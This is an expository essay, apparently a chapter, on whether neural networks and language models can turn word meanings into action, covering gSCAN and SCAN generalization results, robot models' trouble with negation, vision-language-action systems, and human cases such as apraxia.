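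Given the request itself, GPT-2 continued: "If the blade is still on, place it in your pocket." This is bad advice, but it is weak evidence about what GPT-2 had learned about knives, because GPT-2 was trained only to continue text, and people write stories in which characters give bad advice. Better evidence came from agents that researchers had trained to act.

### "Not" and south-west

By 2020 several groups had trained neural networks to follow simple instructions in simulated rooms and grids. These agents could often combine what they had learned in new ways. For example, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent to lift many small objects and to put some of them on a bed or a tray (*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent*, 2019). When instructed to put the other objects there, the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

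The word "not" was harder. The agent faced two objects in a simulated room and received an instruction either to find a box or to find something that was not a box. It learned both kinds of instruction for some objects, then had to follow "not" instructions about objects it had only learned to find. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Number of objects used to teach "not" | Correct with other objects |
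|---|---|
| 6 | 40% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 78% |

After training with six objects, the agent was more likely to go to the object it should have avoided than to the other one. Hill and colleagues suspect it had learned "not a box" as something like a list of the other training objects. According to Lake and Murphy, accuracy with new objects in a flat grid world was below 50% even after training with 20 objects.

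Lake and Murphy conclude that the agent's "not" was too closely tied to particular experiences. Hill and colleagues emphasize the improvement, and note that experience with 100 objects is not far from what a person has. They also found that richer surroundings helped. An agent that could move around and look at two objects learned to combine colour and shape words perfectly, while a similar network that saw only single still pictures was right 80% of the time with new combinations. This somewhat supports the idea that acting helps a learner form reusable word meanings, though the agent may have benefited simply from seeing more views of each object.

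The south-west test comes from gSCAN, which Ruis, Lake and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020). An agent on a small grid receives a command such as "walk to the red circle" and has to produce the actions that carry it out, such as turning left or walking one square. None of the more than 300,000 training examples had a target south-west of the agent. The agent got 97.7% of ordinary commands right and none of those with a target to the south-west. It usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to turn. Its attention was on the correct square, so it had apparently identified the target but could not get there.

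Lake and Murphy take this as a sign that the agent's concept of moving was tied to its training. But the commands never contain the word "south-west", so the agent did not misunderstand a word for a direction. It always started facing east, and reaching a target to the south-west took a combination of turns it had never had to produce. It also had to write the whole route in advance, without seeing where each step took it.

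### What became of these tests

Later researchers solved much of gSCAN, but no single model solved all of it:

| gSCAN test | Ruis and colleagues, 2020 | Qiu and colleagues, 2021 | Setzler and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands | 97.7% | over 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Circles of a size never before called "small" | 35.0% | 99.0% | 53.9% |
| Target to the south-west | 0% | 0% | 43.6% |
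| "Cautiously", after one example | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, used a general-purpose transformer in which information could flow both ways between the words and the grid. The model learned that "small" depends on the other objects in view, which Lake and Murphy had listed among the failures, but it made no progress on the south-west test. It also needed many training examples for such a small vocabulary, and on most tests its scores dropped markedly when it had less than about 40% of them.

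The first substantial progress on the south-west problem came from *Recursive Decoding* (Setzler, Howland and Phillips, 2022), which let the agent see the updated grid after each action before choosing the next. It also varied the direction the agent faced at the start. On simple walking commands, the agent reached the south-west target 86% of the time. Its score in the table is lower because it often took a valid route that differed from the official answer. Varying the starting direction without showing the agent the updated grid raised the score only to 0.3%. The original failure therefore came largely from having to plan an unfamiliar route without seeing the result of each step, which people seldom have to do.

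The word "cautiously" supports the objection better. Qiu and colleagues' agent reached the right square in about 98% of these cases but didn't move in the right way. But gSCAN uses "cautiously" for a fixed routine of looking both ways before each step, and a person might not work that out from a single example either.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer but changed its training, giving it a long series of small tasks. In one task, it might see examples of "jump twice" and "skip" and then have to carry out a new instruction combining "skip" with other words. The next task introduced other words or other meanings, so the network couldn't rely on memorized meanings and had to learn how to pick up a meaning from a few examples and reuse it. On new instructions in an invented language, people responded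 correctly 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%, and the network made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people.

Lake and Baroni also tested the method on SCAN, a text-only forerunner of gSCAN. In one SCAN test, a model sees one example of "jump" and must then follow commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer with ordinary training made errors 99.27% of the time, compared with 0.22% for one trained with the new method. The network still failed on every command that required a longer sequence of actions than it had practised. They conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks.

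This result narrows the objection considerably, because it shows that an ordinary network, with no built-in symbols or rules, can learn to use words in reusable ways if its training requires it. But training may not be the only obstacle. Lake and Baroni note that their network also lacks a way to produce new symbols, and that their method alone will not let a standard network handle tasks unlike those it has practised. SCAN also has no objects to find or handle. The method has since worked on spatial puzzles. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) reports that a small network trained this way did better on them than GPT-4o and other general models of the time.

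Long sequences are still a problem for language models. *Grid-Bench* (2026) gave six of them a text grid, explicit rules and a list of changes, and asked for the final grid. Accuracy fell sharply as the list grew, and some models that were about equally good at single changes differed substantially on long lists. Since the models were given the rules, their errors came from applying them repeatedly. An agent that could look at the grid after each change, as Setzler and colleagues' agent did, would have much less to keep track of.

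### From continuing text to taking action

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used post-training to make versions of GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. The small model is unlikely to have learned more about the world than the large one, so post-training must mainly have made it treat instructions as something to carry out. GPT-2's advice about the knife therefore seems an even poorer measure of what it had learned about the world.

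Software agents were the next step. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, an ordinary program that prompts the model, passes its commands to other tools and shows it the results. The model still produces only text, as Lake and Murphy said, but the text can now be a command to click a button or run a program. This mostly closes the gap between words and actions for requests about software.

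Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, tested whether the same approach works for requests about physical space. They wrote programs that showed rooms and videos on a screen, with controls for moving around and marking things. An agent based on Google's Gemini models operated all of these programs by mouse and keyboard. Aggarwal and Welleck entered the agent in four competitions. In one, the agent had to find its way to a place described in words. It came sixth, ending within three metres of it 87.3% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the best entry.

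The competition the agent won is closer to the knife request. Given a description of an action such as opening a drawer, the agent had to mark the exact part of a three-dimensional scan that a person would use, such as the handle. It scored only 25.9 out of 100 on a strict measure, and the next best entry scored 21.5. The software also included a specialized model that suggested likely parts, so the agent did not have to rely on general knowledge alone. The agent only had to mark the handle on a scan, which is much easier than gripping it.

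### One request through a robot

Many current robot models start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from text and pictures, and add training on movement. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model. One of the more elaborate is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence. As Ai, Amin and colleagues describe it in *π0.7* (2026), a request such as "clean the kitchen" leads to movement in four steps:

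1. A planning model looks at the scene and writes the next small task in words, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image-generating model draws what the robot's cameras should see shortly afterwards if the task is going well.
3. The main network takes in the words, these target images, the current and recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It started as Google's Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters.
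4. A smaller network with 860 million parameters reads the main network's internal vectors and produces a short series of motor commands. The robot carries out some or all of them, and the system then looks again.

The target images are there because words leave out too much. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should take hold of the handle. The word vectors evidently didn't provide enough guidance, but this may not support Lake and Murphy, since the words don't tell a person how to grip the handle either. People get that from looking at the handle and from years of practice with doors.

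Physical Intelligence's summary of *π0.7* (2026) mentions "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the model recombines skills to do things it was never trained to do. In one example, the robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a new task for it, while a person talked it through the steps. This shows that it could connect each instruction with a suitable skill in an unfamiliar situation, but it relied on the coach to know which steps an air fryer requires. The researchers could then train the planning model on the coaching, so that the robot did the task without help. Their example labels for the training data include "pick up the knife", so success with that request would not show that π0.7 can recombine skills.

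*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports success rates with unfamiliar objects for another model, VLAct. VLAct is a vision-language model that received an extra stage of training for robot control before it learned particular tasks. On long tasks in which some or all of the objects were new, including a toy chicken and a pepper, it scored 82.5%. A comparable model without the extra stage scored 47.5%, and it often missed objects or failed to recover after a bad grasp. On familiar kinds of short one-armed tasks, VLAct scored 92.5% and the comparison model scored 77.5%. VLAct's advantage was larger on the tasks with new objects, but those tasks were also longer. The exact figures are uncertain because each task was attempted only ten times.

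Google's current system divides the work in a similar way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that plans and another that controls the robot's body. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid robot walks to a table, picks up the can and carries it to the shelf. The announcement gives no success rates.

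### How much comes from text?

None of these systems can show what text alone contributes, because they are built on models that were also trained on pictures. They can still give some idea of what general training contributes compared with experience of movement.

Aggarwal and Welleck took Qwen3.5, an ordinary vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks in which a pair of simulated robot arms handled a gift box. They added no special network for movement, so the model wrote its motor commands as text. It succeeded in 56% of 1,000 new cases. π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model with extensive prior robot training, learned from the same demonstrations and succeeded in 59%.

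A general model can match a specialized one after a modest amount of training on demonstrations, at least on two simulated tasks. However, Qwen3.5 is more than twice the size of π0.5. The experiment also didn't test a version of Qwen3.5 without the earlier training on text and pictures, so it doesn't show how much of the 56% came from that training and how much from the demonstrations.

Another experiment shows that general training can leave a model unable to predict the result of a specific movement. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a vision-language planner had to place cans with a real robot arm. It succeeded only 10% of the time because it could not foresee that the can would hit a rim. The researchers then added a model that predicts what the cameras will show after a given movement, adapted to the robot with ten exploratory attempts. Success rose to 70% with one can and 60% with another.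 The planner had understood the request well enough, and any language model can explain that one has to lift a can over a rim, but the planner could not tell whether a given movement would clear this particular rim. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found a similar pattern in several robot models, which often went for the right object but failed to complete the task.

These results suggest that general training supplies much of what a robot needs to know to identify the object a person means and act on it, and that experience of movement supplies most of the rest. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this while still denying that a body is necessary or sufficient for words to refer, because carrying out a request takes more than reference. The results also fit Lake and Murphy's claim that simply attaching a body would not be enough. But a failure such as a can hitting a rim gives less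 support to their further suggestion that the deficiency lies in the word vectors themselves.

### "Give me a tool, except the knife"

Negation tests more directly whether the problem lies in the words. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, found that current robot models have serious trouble with it. In their opening example, a robot is told "Give me a tool, except the knife" and hands over the knife. They trained π0.5 on ordinary requests for five household tasks and tested it on a real robot arm, where it carried out 91.6% of the ordinary requests but only 12.4% of those that excluded something. In a simulated version with other tasks, the figures were 92.8% and 2.6%. Poor motor skills can't explain the difference, because the robot had the skills it needed.

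Li and colleagues blocked connections inside the model to trace how a request affects the robot's movements. When they stopped the movement network from using the word vectors directly, the robot still moved differently for different requests. But the model could hardly distinguish a permitted object from a forbidden one when they stopped the words from influencing the image vectors. The words therefore affect the movements mainly by changing how the model represents the image. Negation may fail because the word "knife" makes the knife stand out in the image and "except" does too little to reverse the effect.

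A general vision-language model can do better with the same requests. The researchers had a small 2-billion-parameter model look at the scene and rewrite each request without the negation before passing it to π0.5. Success with negated requests in the simulation rose from 2.6% to 55.7%, and reached 94% when the request excluded objects by an attribute. The rewriting model also damaged some ordinary requests, lowering success with them from 92.8% to 71.6%, though a larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. Even so, the experiment shows that knowledge of what "except" means can be available in a language model and still not affect what the robot does.

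Li and colleagues' remedy was to add small layers to π0.5 that learn to recognize a negated request and shift its representation toward that of a permitted one, for example from "any food except the chips" to "the hamburger". On the real robot, success with negated requests rose to 88.8%, with almost no loss on ordinary ones. But the method adapts a model to a given set of negated requests. Unlike Hill and colleagues, Li and colleagues did not test whether the robot could apply "not" to objects that had never been paired with the word in training. On that point, Lake and Murphy's criticism still applies to robot models in 2026.

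### Describing and doing

The gap between describing and acting also appears without a robot. In 2000 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson used it to argue against Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA). People read about Marissa, who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with leaves instead, or, in another version, with water. They found using leaves sensible and using water absurd, because they know what a sweater can hold. LSA's similarity scores did not distinguish between the two versions, since neither "leaves" nor "water" has much to do with pillows.

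In 2022 Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer language models. Only GPT-3 was sensitive to the difference, and it accounted for about a third of the effect on people's judgments. A leading model today would very probably choose the leaves, though its training data may also include descriptions of the experiment. The tests with keys and taped boxes showed that inventing such a use is harder than recognizing one.

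*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, tests whether models can use the abstract concepts they define. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme. Across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it. The researchers argue that an exam designed for people can't reveal this kind of failure, because a person who gives the right definition can usually use the concept.

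Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are more reliable. However, both *Grid-Bench* and the elementary exam by Kelly and colleagues show that recent models can get something right once but not consistently. One right answer is therefore still an imperfect guide to how a model will use the same knowledge elsewhere. Neither test requires definitions, so they can't show how far the gap that Mancoridis and colleagues found has closed.

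*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), by Thomas Schmied and colleagues, tested small versions of Google's Gemma 2 on a game with several buttons that gave different average rewards. To do well, a player has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as those that have already given rewards. The models correctly worked out a standard rule for balancing the two in 87% of cases. Even when their reasoning was correct, they chose the button with the best rewards so far 58% of the time and the button indicated by their own calculation only 21% of the time.

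Training the models further, with rewards for the results of their choices, narrowed this gap. Developers now use training by reward extensively for software agents, and Aggarwal and Welleck credit it with much of those agents' recent progress. The gap is therefore probably smaller in leading models, but a model that gives a correct explanation will not necessarily act on it.

### People who know and cannot do

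People also fail to act on what they know. Someone who can explain why a lottery ticket is a bad purchase may still buy one. Physics students who can recite Newton's third law, that two objects push on each other equally hard, often say that a truck hitting a car pushes harder than the car pushes back. We would say these students only partly understand the law, and it seems fair to say the same of a model that can define a rhyme scheme but not use it.

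Apraxia, a condition caused by brain damage, is more relevant to the knife example. Some people with apraxia can name a tool and explain what it is for but can't make the movements needed to use it, although they are not paralyzed. Psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza have used such cases to argue that knowing what a hammer is does not depend on being able to use one. If they are right, the requirement about instructions can cover only the knowledge that would guide the right movement in a working body, not skilled movement itself. Lake and Murphy apply the same standard to programs without eyes or hands.

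By that standard, the robot that could not clear the rim has a problem like apraxia, and the robot that hands over the knife has almost the opposite problem. A person with apraxia who hears "anything except the knife" will reach for the spoon, though they may fumble with it, whereas the second robot grips well but picks up the knife.
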